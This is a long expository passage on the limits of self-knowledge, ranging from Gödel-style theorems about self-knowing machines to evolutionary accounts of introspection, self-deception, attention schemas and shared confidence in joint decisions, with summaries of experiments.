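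Alexander (2018) proved the counterpart in *A machine that knows its own code*. His machine is truthful and knows its exact code, but it doesn't know that it is truthful. It therefore can't use its truthfulness to argue that E must run forever. E does run forever, searching for a statement that the machine never comes to know, and an outsider who knows that the machine is truthful can easily see this.

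Alexander constructs the machine from a list of axioms that includes arithmetic and a statement meaning "I know exactly what program number *n* lists". For each *n*, some program lists everything that follows from these axioms. The recursion theorem guarantees that for at least one *n*, program *n* itself lists everything that follows from the axioms for that *n*, which makes the statement true.

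Alexander also ranked a group of machines so that each knows the exact code of every machine below it, and knows that those machines and itself are truthful. One machine can therefore know both another machine's code and that the other machine is truthful, which the other machine could not know together about itself. However, two machines cannot both know these things about each other. If they did, each could work out its own code and truthfulness from what the other knows, and Reinhardt's contradiction would follow.

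### Agents that make mistakes

Real mathematicians are not truthful machines. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must differ in colour. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw in 1890. An inconsistent formal system is also a poor model of people, because people who hold contradictory beliefs do not therefore believe everything.

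In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) explains a theorem he published in 2006 that applies even to agents that make mistakes. It covers any agent, including a person, a robot or a team, and any software S meant to determine whether programs eventually stop. Suppose the agent can prove, for every program, which answer S gives, if any, and whether that answer is wrong. The agent can be wrong about everything else. According to the theorem, the agent can then prove that it outdoes S on at least one program.

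That program, S′, resembles the contrary voter. It runs S to find out whether S′ stops, then does the opposite of what S answers. If S never answers, S′ waits forever. Either way, S fails to give a correct answer. The agent can prove whether S answers wrongly or not at all, so it can work out what S′ does and prove that S will never answer correctly. The agent could not outdo S in this way if S were as capable as the agent, so no agent can prove all these things about software that matches its own ability.

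Whether this limits understanding depends on what understanding requires. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that people don't really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth turns this into "Knuth's Thesis", that fully understanding a phenomenon requires, among other things, being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. He neither accepts nor rejects the thesis. Knuth himself asked only that people express what they know as an algorithm.

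The theorem requires extremely demanding deductions. Consider a one-line program that answers "runs forever" about every program. To prove in every case whether this answer is wrong, someone would have to find out whether each possible program stops. Turing proved that no computer can do that in general, and there is no sign that people can, even though a child could understand the one-line program. Charlesworth notes that the requirement could be much weaker. The proof only needs the agent to know how S handles S′, but a theorem with that weaker requirement is mainly about a single program designed to defeat S.

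*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) applies a related theorem to people. Either no computer can exactly reproduce an agent's answers, or there is at least one program for which the agent cannot correctly answer whether it stops or runs forever. The agent does not have to prove its answer, but only its first answer counts. The reason is much the same as before. If a computer could reproduce the agent's answers, a programmer could use it to build a program that does the opposite of what the agent says it will do.

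Charlesworth infers that people can never fully comprehend human cognition. He points out that the limit also applies to any finite group of people, including a team of specialists with computers. But it also applies to a rock, which he gives as a possible example, because a rock never answers, so the limit reveals little about how well people can understand themselves. Someone outside the group may also be able to answer the question that the group cannot, by finding out what the group will answer. Charlesworth says that his theorem does not diminish the importance of continuing work on simulating the mind and brain.

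### Proof and evidence

Gödel's conclusion was more cautious than Lucas's. In his 1951 Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems it can never solve. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes a formal framework in which this either-or statement is provable. Results by Reinhardt and Carlson imply that the same framework contains no proof that the mind surpasses every machine.

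Koellner stresses that the debate is only about the mathematical output of an idealised mind. Lucas likewise wrote of "an idealised and immortal I". Actual people prove a finite number of theorems before they die, and a computer could print any finite list. None of this work addresses whether a machine could reproduce a person's memory, perception or everyday choices.

The theorems also allow evidence that falls short of proof. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, Shapiro (2006) writes that if an idealised version of him is a particular machine, he cannot prove with mathematical certainty that he is that machine, but he may have very good inductive evidence for it, meaning evidence from observed cases. He credits Gödel with making essentially the same point in the Gibbs lecture.

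Suppose researchers scan a mathematician's brain, write a program based on the scan, and give her and the program ten thousand new problems. If the program produces the same answers as she does, including the same mistakes, she has excellent reason to believe that it describes how she does mathematics. She might be wrong, because the two could differ on the next problem, but the same is true of any scientific model. None of these theorems prevents her from collecting more evidence.

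One person who heard Benacerraf explain his result concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible. Benacerraf declined to take sides. The conclusion would follow only if psychologists had to prove their theories the way mathematicians prove theorems, which no other science requires.

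## Why natural selection might leave a mind unable to see its own workings

The theorems about self-reference apply to minds however they arose, but the four-step argument begins with a premise about evolution, that natural selection rewards what a mind does and not insight into how the mind does it. One argument for this premise is that the disadvantages of such insight would have outweighed its benefits for our ancestors. Another is that people understand themselves with an ability that evolved for understanding others. A third is that ignorance of their own motives may have helped people deceive others. These arguments predict different kinds of mistakes, so the mistakes people actually make about themselves are evidence for or against each argument.

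### The no-benefit argument

Natural selection favours a trait only if it affects survival or reproduction. Earl (2014), in *The biological function of consciousness*, argues that consciousness can have been useful only by changing what an animal did, because it did not improve the body as better camouflage or faster legs would. The same is true of access to a mental process. If an animal could observe how it recognises snakes, but still fled from the same snakes at the same speed, the access would make no difference to its survival.

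Access also has costs, so it will tend to spread only if

*n* × *g* > *T* + *D* + *E*

*n* is the number of occasions on which access leads to a better decision, and *g* is the average gain on each. *T* is the loss from growing and feeding the extra nerve tissue, *D* is the loss from delay, and *E* is the loss from mistakes the animal makes by misreading what it observes. The proper unit for *g*, *T*, *D* and *E* is expected offspring, but energy will do for an illustration.

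In an invented example, a rodent chooses between two bushes 1,000 times in a season, using an unconscious process that weighs smell, colour and memory. A mutant can observe this process. On 20 occasions it notices an error and picks the better bush, gaining 15 units of energy each time, or 300 in all. But the extra tissue uses 200 units over the season, pausing to look uses 0.1 units per choice, or 100 in all, and five misreadings lose 15 units each, or 75 in all. These losses total 375 units, more than the mutant gains, so its descendants will tend to die out. If the food supply were more changeable and observing the process improved 30 choices instead of 20, the mutant would gain 450 units and the trait would tend to spread.

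A mutation could also correct the weighing itself, which would give the rodent the same 20 better choices without the extra tissue or the pauses. Selection is therefore most likely to favor access when errors vary too much for an inherited correction to work, and when trial and error is too slow.

A rough summary may bring a net benefit even if full access doesn't. Suppose another mutant merely feels doubtful when two bushes seem almost equally good, and takes a second look. It makes only 10 of the 20 improvements, gaining 150 units, but uses only 60. The no-benefit argument therefore implies that a mind will have the summaries that gain it more than they use and lack most of the detail, rather than know nothing about itself.

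There is evidence that access would come too late to help with fast movements. According to Earl, people who reach for an object adjust the movement within about 100 to 120 milliseconds of its start, or of a change in the object's position. Most adults need 150 to 300 milliseconds to become aware of such movements. He also describes an experiment in which Hansen and Skavensky swung a hammer at a briefly lit point. When the flash came during a rapid eye movement, they did not consciously see it, but they hit the spot just as quickly and accurately. However, these results concern actions that take a fraction of a second. Someone deciding whether to move to another valley has days to reflect, and *g* may be much larger.

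### Instinct blindness

People often fail to notice that a mental process exists. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness*, attribute this to how well our evolved mental mechanisms work. The claim that a victim of bad luck deserves help seems too obvious to need explaining, but the claim that a man deserves help because he lives off other people sounds bizarre, even though it contains no logical contradiction. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people unconsciously follow rules for social reasoning, much as they follow rules of grammar. These rules are hard to notice because people rarely make the bizarre inferences that would reveal them by contrast.

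Cosmides and Tooby's main evidence comes from a reasoning puzzle called the Wason selection task. Suppose an astrologer says that if a person is a Leo, then that person is brave. The people to check for exceptions are Leos, who might not be brave, and cowards, who might be Leos. Fewer than 10% of people spontaneously realise this. Now suppose that anyone who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on their face. The people to check are those eating cassava and those without tattoos. When the rule concerns a benefit that people must earn in this way, 70 to 90% get it right. The two problems have the same logical form, but the answer to the second seems obvious. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have specialised circuits for detecting cheats, and use them without any awareness of the underlying logic.

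Other psychologists dispute that the circuits explain the difference. In 1995 Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto made versions of the task that didn't involve cheating much easier by changing which cases seemed relevant. Whichever explanation is right, people who find one problem easy and the other hard can't discover why by introspecting.

People overlook a mental process because it runs smoothly, but that does not show that the disadvantages of seeing it would have outweighed the benefits. Instinct blindness is therefore compatible with the no-benefit argument but is not evidence for it. Cosmides and Tooby also do not think the blindness is permanent. In *Evolutionary Psychology* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1993), they complain that psychologists have spent more time on chess and mathematics, which people find hard, than on abilities such as seeing and speaking. To correct this,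 they propose working out what problems our ancestors had to solve, predicting what a mechanism for solving them would do, and testing the prediction by experiment.

### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett called this general pattern "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), his example was termites, which build elaborate mounds although no termite has a plan for one. He thought selection produced a vast range of abilities long before any creature understood any of them, and that human understanding depends on parts of the brain that understand nothing.

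Dennett also compared consciousness to the desktop on a computer screen. A user can delete a file by dragging its icon to a bin, without knowing where the computer stored the file. The icons are useful because they leave out almost everything that happens inside the machine. Computer designers call this a "user illusion", and Dennett held that our view of our own minds is one too. If he was right, people see a simplified picture of their thinking and easily mistake it for the thinking itself. This picture may mislead them, but it doesn't particularly tend to make them think better of themselves.

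Dennett's comparison seems to require someone inside the head who looks at the screen. In *Quining qualia again. Ten reasons*, Manzotti and Perconti (2026) defend his view that experience has none of the private inner qualities many philosophers believe in, and explain why an inner viewer would not help. If seeing a yellow banana meant having a yellow item on an inner screen, we would still need to explain how the viewer saw that item. The user in the comparison must therefore be the whole person, who relies on the simplified picture when talking and making plans.

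### Borrowing the equipment for reading other minds

The no-benefit argument doesn't explain why people so readily give reasons for what they did instead of saying they don't know. Peter Carruthers's view does explain it. He argues that people learn about their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, using an ability that evolved for interpreting others. Psychologists call this ability mindreading, the everyday skill of working out what people think and want.

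Suppose a man is wondering whether he wants a job abroad. He notices his stomach tighten, pictures himself alone in a rented flat, and tells himself that the money is good. He concludes that he doesn't want the job. He would judge a friend the same way if the friend went pale and changed the subject. The man has more evidence about himself, because only he can notice his mental images and inner speech, but on Carruthers's account he still has to interpret it.

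Carruthers's evolutionary case starts from the claim, which his opponents usually accept, that mindreading helped our ancestors cooperate and compete. An additional inner sense dedicated to one's own attitudes would need its own evolutionary explanation, most likely that it helped individuals monitor and correct their own reasoning. If so, people should be good at such monitoring, and we might also expect to find it in animals that can't read minds. Carruthers argues that the evidence supports neither prediction. A monkey that skips a hard test may be responding to weak or conflicting inclinations rather than thinking about what it knows.

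Mindreading helped people deal with others, which already justified most of the tissue it required, so using it on oneself added little to *T* in the inequality. An inner sense would have had to be useful enough to justify all of its tissue.

### A separate monitor

An inner sense may need very little computation. Nichols (2000), in *The Mind's "I" and the Theory of Mind's "I"*, sets out a rival account, developed with the philosopher Stephen Stich, in which the mind has a "Monitoring Mechanism" that doesn't depend on mindreading. If a woman believes that the shop is shut, the mechanism copies that belief and puts "I believe that" in front of it, so she now also believes that she believes the shop is shut. It does much the same for desires and intentions. This takes so little computation that Carruthers can't rule the mechanism out simply by pointing to the resources an inner sense would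 need.

Nichols's evidence comes partly from children. He reports that they can say what they themselves know or don't know before they can say what other people know or don't know. If they used a single ability to understand themselves and others, they should make the same mistakes about both. In another experiment he discusses, an adult tasted crackers and broccoli, and showed disgust at one and pleasure at the other. Children of fourteen months gave the adult crackers, which they liked themselves, whatever the adult preferred. At eighteen months, children took the adult's preference into account. Nichols infers that the younger children knew their own desires and attributed them to the adult. But a child might hand over a cracker just because crackers seem nice, without thinking about her own desires.

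Autism gives a more direct test. Many autistic children struggle with tasks that require recognising another person's false belief. In one task, a child finds pencils in a candy box and must say what someone who hasn't looked inside will expect to find there. Farrant and colleagues, whose work Nichols describes, expected autistic children to be poor at reporting how they had memorised a list of numbers, but found no significant difference from other children. One autistic child explained that he had joined six and eight into 68. This suggests that self-knowledge can survive when mindreading is impaired, as Nichols and Stich would expect. Carruthers, whose account lets people introspect inner speech, can reply that the child may have remembered saying "sixty-eight" to himself.

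The two accounts disagree less about how people explain themselves. Nichols restricts the mechanism to detecting mental states, and thinks people probably need mindreading to explain and predict their own behaviour. A man might therefore know directly that he wants to leave a party but have to work out why. On either account, his explanation is an interpretation, and it will tend to be wrong when a well-informed friend would also guess wrong.

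### Hiding the truth from oneself

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) develop this theory in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, arguing that a person who knowingly lies may give herself away and must make the extra mental effort to track both the truth and the lie. In their account, someone who believes the falsehood avoids both problems, and others may punish her less if they discover it. Overestimating oneself also produces a confidence that impresses others.

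On the no-benefit argument, insight would be worth having if it required no resources, but on this theory some insight does harm, so selection might remove it even then. That would happen only if knowing the truth did more harm than acting on a false belief. For example, a man who wrongly convinces himself that he is a fine climber may win admirers, but he may also attempt a climb that is too hard for him and fall.

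Von Hippel and Trivers argue that the same person can be both the deceiver and the deceived because mental processes can be partly separate. Someone may keep an accurate memory unconsciously while consciously recalling a more convenient version. A commentary, *Two problems with “self-deception”* (2011), accepts that being wrong can be a social advantage but doubts that there is a single self to deceive. If the mind consists of many separate systems, the one that controls speech may simply have the wrong information.

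### An experiment on confidence and persuasion

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested the theory with 288 people in Munich. Participants took a ten-minute intelligence test. The experimenters then told half of them, the contestants, that they could earn €15 by persuading other participants, face to face, that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about these meetings. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their anonymous group of four, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates.

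Half the people in each group of four are in the top two, so the average estimate should have been 50%. It was 57.8% in the control group and 62.0% among the contestants. The difference of 4.2 percentage points was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049), and it is not significant if one person in the control group who estimated 5% is excluded. However, the difference was larger in a second experiment with 400 people, where the averages were 54.4% and 60.8% (*p* = 0.006).

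The researchers then tested whether confidence helps people persuade. Each contestant saw a coloured ball that gave an unreliable clue to whether they were in the top two. Those in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball and the others had a 25% chance, so some people became more confident by luck. The control group now played employers. Each contestant sat face to face with four employers in turn and told each one, in a single sentence, how likely he or she was to be in the top two. The employers earned more by judging accurately.

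Employers rated contestants who had seen a black ball 5.7 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than others with the same actual result. Schwardmann and van der Weele estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised the rating by about a third of a point. Most of this effect remained after they accounted for the number the contestant had stated, so sincere confidence seems to have helped in ways that words alone did not. In a third of the sessions, employers first received a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. Their ratings followed actual performance, and the contestants' confidence no longer helped. But by chance, few contestants in those sessions received misleading balls, so the result is hard to interpret.

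Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. Their participants looked for feedback in ways that made good news more likely, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

These experiments show that a motive to persuade can distort what people privately believe about themselves. They do not show that this motive explains most overconfidence, because the control groups in Munich were overconfident even with nobody to persuade. They also concern beliefs about ability, not about mental processes. People might gain by hiding their selfish motives from themselves, but they would not gain by hiding how they pick out speech sounds. The theory therefore covers much less of our ignorance than the no-benefit argument does.

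### Objections to the self-deception theory

Harnad (2011), in *Deceiving ourselves about self-deception*, asks why a machine built only to survive and reproduce would need to misinform itself in order to misinform others. Selection could instead have produced a liar with a steady voice. Anyone who thinks self-deception evolved to help us deceive others therefore has to explain why signs of lying are harder to eliminate than knowledge of the truth. One study, *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not*, suggests that self-deception may not eliminate the signs either. People who were unsure how well they had done, and may have been deceiving themselves, still showed skin responses like those of people who were lying. The researchers call this interpretation speculative, and an ordinary observer can't see skin responses.

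Self-deception may also make people worse at understanding others. According to *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), people who can't see their own deceit are likely to lose insight into other people's. If people use the same mindreading ability on themselves and others, as Carruthers believes, this loss could be large.

Other critics accept that people deceive themselves but explain it differently. Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, suggests that self-deception evolved because it benefits the self-deceiver directly. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Trivers answers one version of this idea by arguing that feeling good does not in itself help anyone survive or reproduce, and that selection could have supplied any extra motivation people needed without distorting their beliefs. Mercier (2011), in *Self-deception*, treats the distortions as by-products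 of people's tendency to think well of themselves, their habit of looking for reasons that support their opinions, and their lack of access to unconscious processes. If he is right, self-deception results partly from ordinary ignorance of our own minds, and selection did not need to favour self-deception for its own sake.

People's mistakes about themselves are not always flattering. Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, repeats and adapts a 2005 experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which participants voted on whether to award a bonus by performance or by lottery. When the task was hard and real money was at stake, most apparently expected to do worse than others. Evidence can also weaken flattering beliefs. In *The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception*, people who had cheated by looking at the answers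 came to overrate their ability, but the effect faded over later tests once they received bad results.

### How to tell the explanations apart

A tired manager might reject a job applicant without realising that her tiredness is the reason. If the no-benefit argument fully explains her ignorance, she should have no idea why she did it, and any guesses she makes should be as likely to embarrass her as to flatter her. If she is interpreting herself as Carruthers describes, she should give a plausible reason, such as the applicant's lack of experience, and an onlooker with the same information should tend to give it too. If she is deceiving herself to deceive others, her reason should make her look fairer than the onlooker's does, especially when she has someone to convince.

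Each explanation could be right in some cases. People may have no idea how they recall a name, guess at why they liked a film, and flatter themselves about why they didn't give to charity. Experimenters can measure how often people make each kind of error, but it is harder to find out why the errors evolved.

Under Cosmides and Tooby's strict test, researchers can call a trait an adaptation only if they show that it is especially well designed for its supposed function and is not better explained as a by-product. This test is hard to apply to a missing ability, which has no design to examine. Most imaginable abilities never evolved, often perhaps because the right mutations never occurred. Nobody has measured *T*, *D* or *E* for access to a human mental process, so anyone can choose numbers that produce the known result, much as different numbers produced opposite results in the rodent example.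 Researchers can test the no-benefit argument only by using it to predict differences that nobody has yet looked for, such as better access to slow, unfamiliar decisions than to quick, routine ones.

The same problem affects stories about abilities that people do have. Nichols suggests that a monitoring mechanism could have helped our ancestors plan, since someone who knows she intends to go to the post office can arrange to buy a present on the way. But he does not claim that the mechanism evolved for planning. That claim would require comparisons between species, and he had none that addressed the question directly.

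Even an apparent benefit of overconfidence may be a statistical illusion. Earlier researchers had found that very overconfident children kept up their performance better over a memory task than less confident children did. Hu, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children’s Learning?*, but traced it to how researchers had selected the children. A child whose first score is low through bad luck looks overconfident, and will probably do better next time whatever she believes.

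Schwardmann and van der Weele avoided this problem by assigning people to groups at random, so they could show that the prospect of persuading someone raised confidence. But the experiment would have had the same result if people had learned in childhood that sincere boasts work better than insincere ones.

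## Why natural selection might favour some self-knowledge

The no-benefit argument is compatible with self-knowledge whose benefits to an animal outweigh the resources it uses, such as the rodent's vague feeling of doubt. Researchers have proposed several ways our ancestors might have benefited from knowing something about their own minds, and each would favour a different kind of knowledge.

### Understanding others by looking inward

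Humphrey (1982), in *Consciousness*, tells what he calls a just-so story about why people can introspect. He imagines ancestors who had capable brains but could not introspect, though they could still explain behaviour from the outside. One of them might explain why he was at the larder by noting that five hours had passed since his last meal. A person who feels hungry has a quicker explanation, and it also works for other people, since anyone else at the larder is probably hungry too.

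Humphrey thinks this shortcut became valuable when our ancestors began living in cooperative groups on the African savanna, at least three or four million years ago. They depended on one another but still competed, so those who best understood their companions did best. Someone who had to gather evidence about everybody from scratch would have been at a disadvantage to someone who could start from what he knew of his own mind.

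If Humphrey is right, *g* in the inequality includes whatever a person gains by predicting friends and rivals, and *n* is large because people deal with each other all day. But the shortcut works only to the extent that people are alike. Someone who loves heights will misjudge a companion who fears them, much as the fourteen-month-olds in the cracker experiment misjudged an adult who preferred broccoli.

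Other writers think that understanding others came first. In *The Origins of Self*, Edwardes argues that awareness of others came early in primate evolution, and that people build their picture of themselves from the pictures other people offer them. Carruthers also thinks that people took an ability for reading others and applied it to themselves. If either is right, our ancestors could read other minds before they had much self-knowledge, so the need to read others doesn't explain how self-knowledge began.

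If Humphrey is right, natural selection would favour only a coarse kind of insight. He claims only a limited correspondence between the conscious mind and the workings of the brain. The feeling of hunger corresponds to some brain state, but a hungry person learns nothing about nerve cells from it. A man who recognises jealousy in a rival can guess what the rival will do without knowing how brains produce jealousy.

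### The good regulator theorem

A more general argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. If so, a brain that controls itself would seem to need a model of itself.

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some state *S*, a regulator gives some response *R*, and the two together produce an outcome *Z*. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot, and a device can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. They count the device as successful if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure this variation by the outcome's entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each outcome and the sum is over all outcomes. The entropy is zero if the room always ends up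 at the same temperature.

To prove this, suppose that on mild days the device sometimes does nothing, which leaves the room at 20 degrees, and sometimes heats it to 23. If 20 degrees is the more common outcome overall, always doing nothing on mild days would lower the entropy, because it would make that outcome even more common. So the best possible device never varies its response to the same state in a way that changes the outcome. It might vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but that would add needless complexity. The simplest of the best devices therefore gives one fixed response to each state of the system, or *R* = *h*(*S*).

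Conant and Ashby call such a device a model of the system, but in this example the "model" is only a list of three instructions that don't mention clouds or walls. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a device that passed on its input unchanged would also count as a model, however complex the system. He adds that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system. A regulator can also succeed in this sense and still produce a disastrous result. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats another writer's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350 °F, an outcome with very low entropy.

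Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that the brain must model its environment. They did not conclude that it must model itself, and a newer theorem does not support that claim either. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) includes agents that regulate their own internal states, such as body temperature. It proves that an observer can always interpret a successful agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently when it senses something new.

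A lizard might keep its temperature safe by basking and hiding at the right times. An observer could list combinations of the lizard's state and the time of day that are safe and lead only to other combinations on the list. If "hiding" appears on the list only with midday and afternoon, the observer can treat a hiding lizard as believing that it is midday or afternoon. Although the lizard is regulating itself, these beliefs are about the time of day. Such beliefs can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to a doorstop, which holds a door open but has only one state, so its supposed beliefs never change.

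Wentworth proves that, under stricter conditions, a regulator does need to store a model. It must make the best possible decisions and keep early information until later, storing information must use resources, and later events must be able to change which decision it faces. The regulator then has to store the probabilities of the system's possible states. Similarly, a woman who reads a train timetable before she knows her destination has to remember more of it than someone who already knows theirs.

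A mind could meet these conditions with respect to itself, for example if it had to judge how reliable a memory was before knowing what would depend on that memory. Even then, it would need to store only an estimate of the memory's reliability, not an account of how memory works.

### Controlling attention

Signals in the brain compete, and the winners have more influence on memory and action. A loud bang can win this competition by itself, but people can also direct their attention towards whatever suits their goals. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano and his colleagues propose that the brain directs attention better with a simplified model of its own attention, which they call an attention schema (Graziano and Webb, 2015, *The attention schema theory*).

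Graziano and Webb compare the attention schema to the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. Women who wore feathered hats came to allow for the feathers when they moved, as if the hat were part of the head. Someone whose arm is numb and out of sight has trouble moving it accurately, because the brain has lost track of where it is. The body schema leaves out most of the body's detail, and Graziano and Webb likewise describe the attention schema as a "cartoon sketch". It contains nothing about competing signals or nerve impulses, because the brain doesn't need that information to direct attention. *Illusionism Big and Small* explains that the attention schema is also not a deliberate thought about attention.

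Graziano and Webb also use the theory to explain why people believe they have a mysterious inner awareness. The attention schema could help the brain control attention even if that explanation is wrong.

In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) tested how useful such a schema is with a computer program that learned by trial and error to catch a falling ball. Random black pixels filled the screen and hid the ball, except inside a small window that the program could move. The window represented attention. The program could also move a black square on a separate display, with no set rule for how to use it.

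With half the pixels black, the trained program scored 3.74 out of 4 for keeping the ball in the window and 1.73 out of 2 for catching it. When the researchers made the square move at random, the scores fell to 0.93 and −0.03. A program trained without the square did even worse. A separate network, trained to predict which of 64 positions the window was in, was right 60% of the time from the main display alone and 81% when the square was included. The program had therefore learned to use the square to track its own attention.

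The square followed the window only approximately, but a different program with an exact copy of the window's position built in did not score significantly better, so rough hints were enough. The square was most useful at intermediate levels of noise. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window stood out clearly and the program barely needed a record of the window's position.

These results fit the idea that a self-model is worth having when one's own state is important and hard to observe. But the researchers made the square the same size as the window and started it in the same place, so the program only had to learn how to use a record they had partly set up. The program also gave up nothing to have the square, whereas an animal would have to grow and feed the tissue for an attention schema.

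An attention schema may also help in understanding other minds. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell and Ziman (2024) found that networks with a schema were better at classifying what other networks were attending to, and that other networks could classify their attention more easily. Pairs of these networks also did better at a joint painting task that required each to predict the other. Adding other kinds of complexity did not explain the improvement. Humphrey might have expected a model of oneself to help in dealing with others in this way.

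### Telling a partner how sure one is

Much of the brain's self-monitoring happens without awareness. Frith (2012), in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, describes an experiment with skilled typists in which researchers secretly corrected some of their mistakes on the screen and inserted others they had not made. The typists slowed down after their real mistakes, even the corrected ones, but not after the inserted ones. Yet many took the blame for the inserted mistakes and never noticed the corrected ones.

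If automatic monitoring works this well, the ability to report how sure we are must have some other use. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, suggest that it helps people coordinate. One part of a brain can directly use reliability signals from another part, but not from another person's brain. Two hunters who disagree about where a rabbit went can choose better if each tells the other how good a view he had.

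Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally interacting minds*, measured how much people gain by sharing their confidence. Two partners each saw two brief displays of six striped patches. In one of the displays, one patch differed slightly in contrast from the others, and each partner had to say which display it was. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, *s*, by how quickly the answers became reliable as the difference in contrast grew. They compared the results with a formula for the sensitivity of a pair who share their confidence:

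> *s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

*Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, a later study of pairs who communicated by touch, sets out the same formula. The formula follows from a simple model of perception. Each person's impression is the true difference in contrast, *c*, plus random noise of typical size *σ*. Their sensitivity, *s*, is proportional to 1/*σ*, and their confidence is the impression divided by *σ*. If the partners add their confidences together, the signal in the total is *c*/*σ*₁ + *c*/*σ*₂, which is proportional to *s*₁ + *s*₂. After the division, each person's noise has a typical size of 1, and two independent noises of that size add up to one of size √2. Dividing signal by noise gives the formula, (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/√2.

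For two equal partners, the formula gives √2 times the sensitivity of either one, a gain of about 41%. But the pair does worse than its better member if the weaker partner's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1 (about 41%) of the stronger one's. A poor observer's confidence is mostly noise, and the pair gives it the same weight as a good observer's. If the partners also knew how reliable each of them was, they could weight their impressions accordingly and reach a sensitivity of √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never lower than the better partner's. The table shows both results when one partner has a sensitivity of 10.

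| Other partner's sensitivity | Pair sharing confidence | Pair also allowing for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 4.1 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 10.2 |

The formula fitted the results very well. Pairs with nearly equal sensitivity did better than their more sensitive member did alone, provided they could talk freely, while very unequal pairs did worse. Frith adds that partners gained by talking even if nobody told them whether they were right. Partners who were told but could not talk gained nothing.

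The pairs, who spoke Danish, invented their own scales of confidence. One pair's scale ran from "sure" to "totally unsure", and another's from "saw it well" to "only saw a blank". Pairs that settled sooner on a small set of phrases gained more. In a follow-up study, *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, the researchers gave one partner noisier displays. According to Frith, such pairs no longer did worse than their better member when they used a non-verbal scale that the experimenters supplied. But equal partners gained less from this scale than from talking.

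People can benefit from each other's confidence without any discussion. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) reproduced the gain for people who had never interacted by taking the more confident person's answer each time. This rule depends on more confident answers being more accurate, so it may do harm on questions that mislead most people.

The partners in Bahrami's study had good reason to be honest with each other because they were working towards the same answer. But in the Munich experiment, people became privately more confident when they expected a chance to earn money by persuading others. Selection could therefore have favoured confidence that is accurate among partners but inflated among rivals.

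Frith believes that the kind of metacognition people can report is unique to humans and evolved because it improved joint decisions. Shea and colleagues distinguish the modest claim that this metacognition helps people coordinate from the bolder claim that it evolved to do so. The experiments support the modest claim, but a present benefit does not prove past selection. Some kinds of joint decision also do not need reportable confidence. Frith notes that honeybees, using a dance that is presumably automatic, make better decisions together than a single bee could, but only for a few fixed problems such as choosing a nest site.

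### Monkeys and infants that know when they don't know

Monitoring can also help an animal that has nobody to consult. In a 2001 experiment by the psychologist Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could usually choose to take a memory test or decline it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a less attractive pellet. The monkeys did better on the tests they chose than on those they had to take, as we would expect if they could tell when they had forgotten. J. David Smith and colleagues had earlier asked monkeys to judge how densely dots filled a box, and found that they tended to decline the borderline cases.

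Critics reply that the monkeys may have learned to decline medium-density boxes because doing so had worked out well before, without any sense of being unsure. This explanation fits Hampton's results less well, because his monkeys had to choose before they saw the test pictures. Shea and colleagues report similar behaviour in rats and pigeons, and in some studies the animals' choices followed signals in their brains more closely than anything the experimenters showed them.

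However, Carruthers argues that an animal could learn to act on a signal in its own brain as automatically as on a picture, without thinking about what it knows. When scientists disrupted the front part of the brain in rodents and monkeys, this changed how well the animals judged their performance but not the performance itself. This suggests that a partly separate system evaluates performance, but that system may be automatic too. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that animals reflect on what they know, but not that their brains carry information about their own reliability or that they benefit from using it.

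Human infants show something similar. In 2016 Louise Goupil and colleagues hid a toy while 20-month-old infants watched, and later had them point to where it was. The researchers let some infants ask for help instead of pointing. These infants did so mainly on difficult trials, and made fewer mistakes than infants who had to decide for themselves. By that age, though, an infant has had many chances to learn that looking puzzled brings help.

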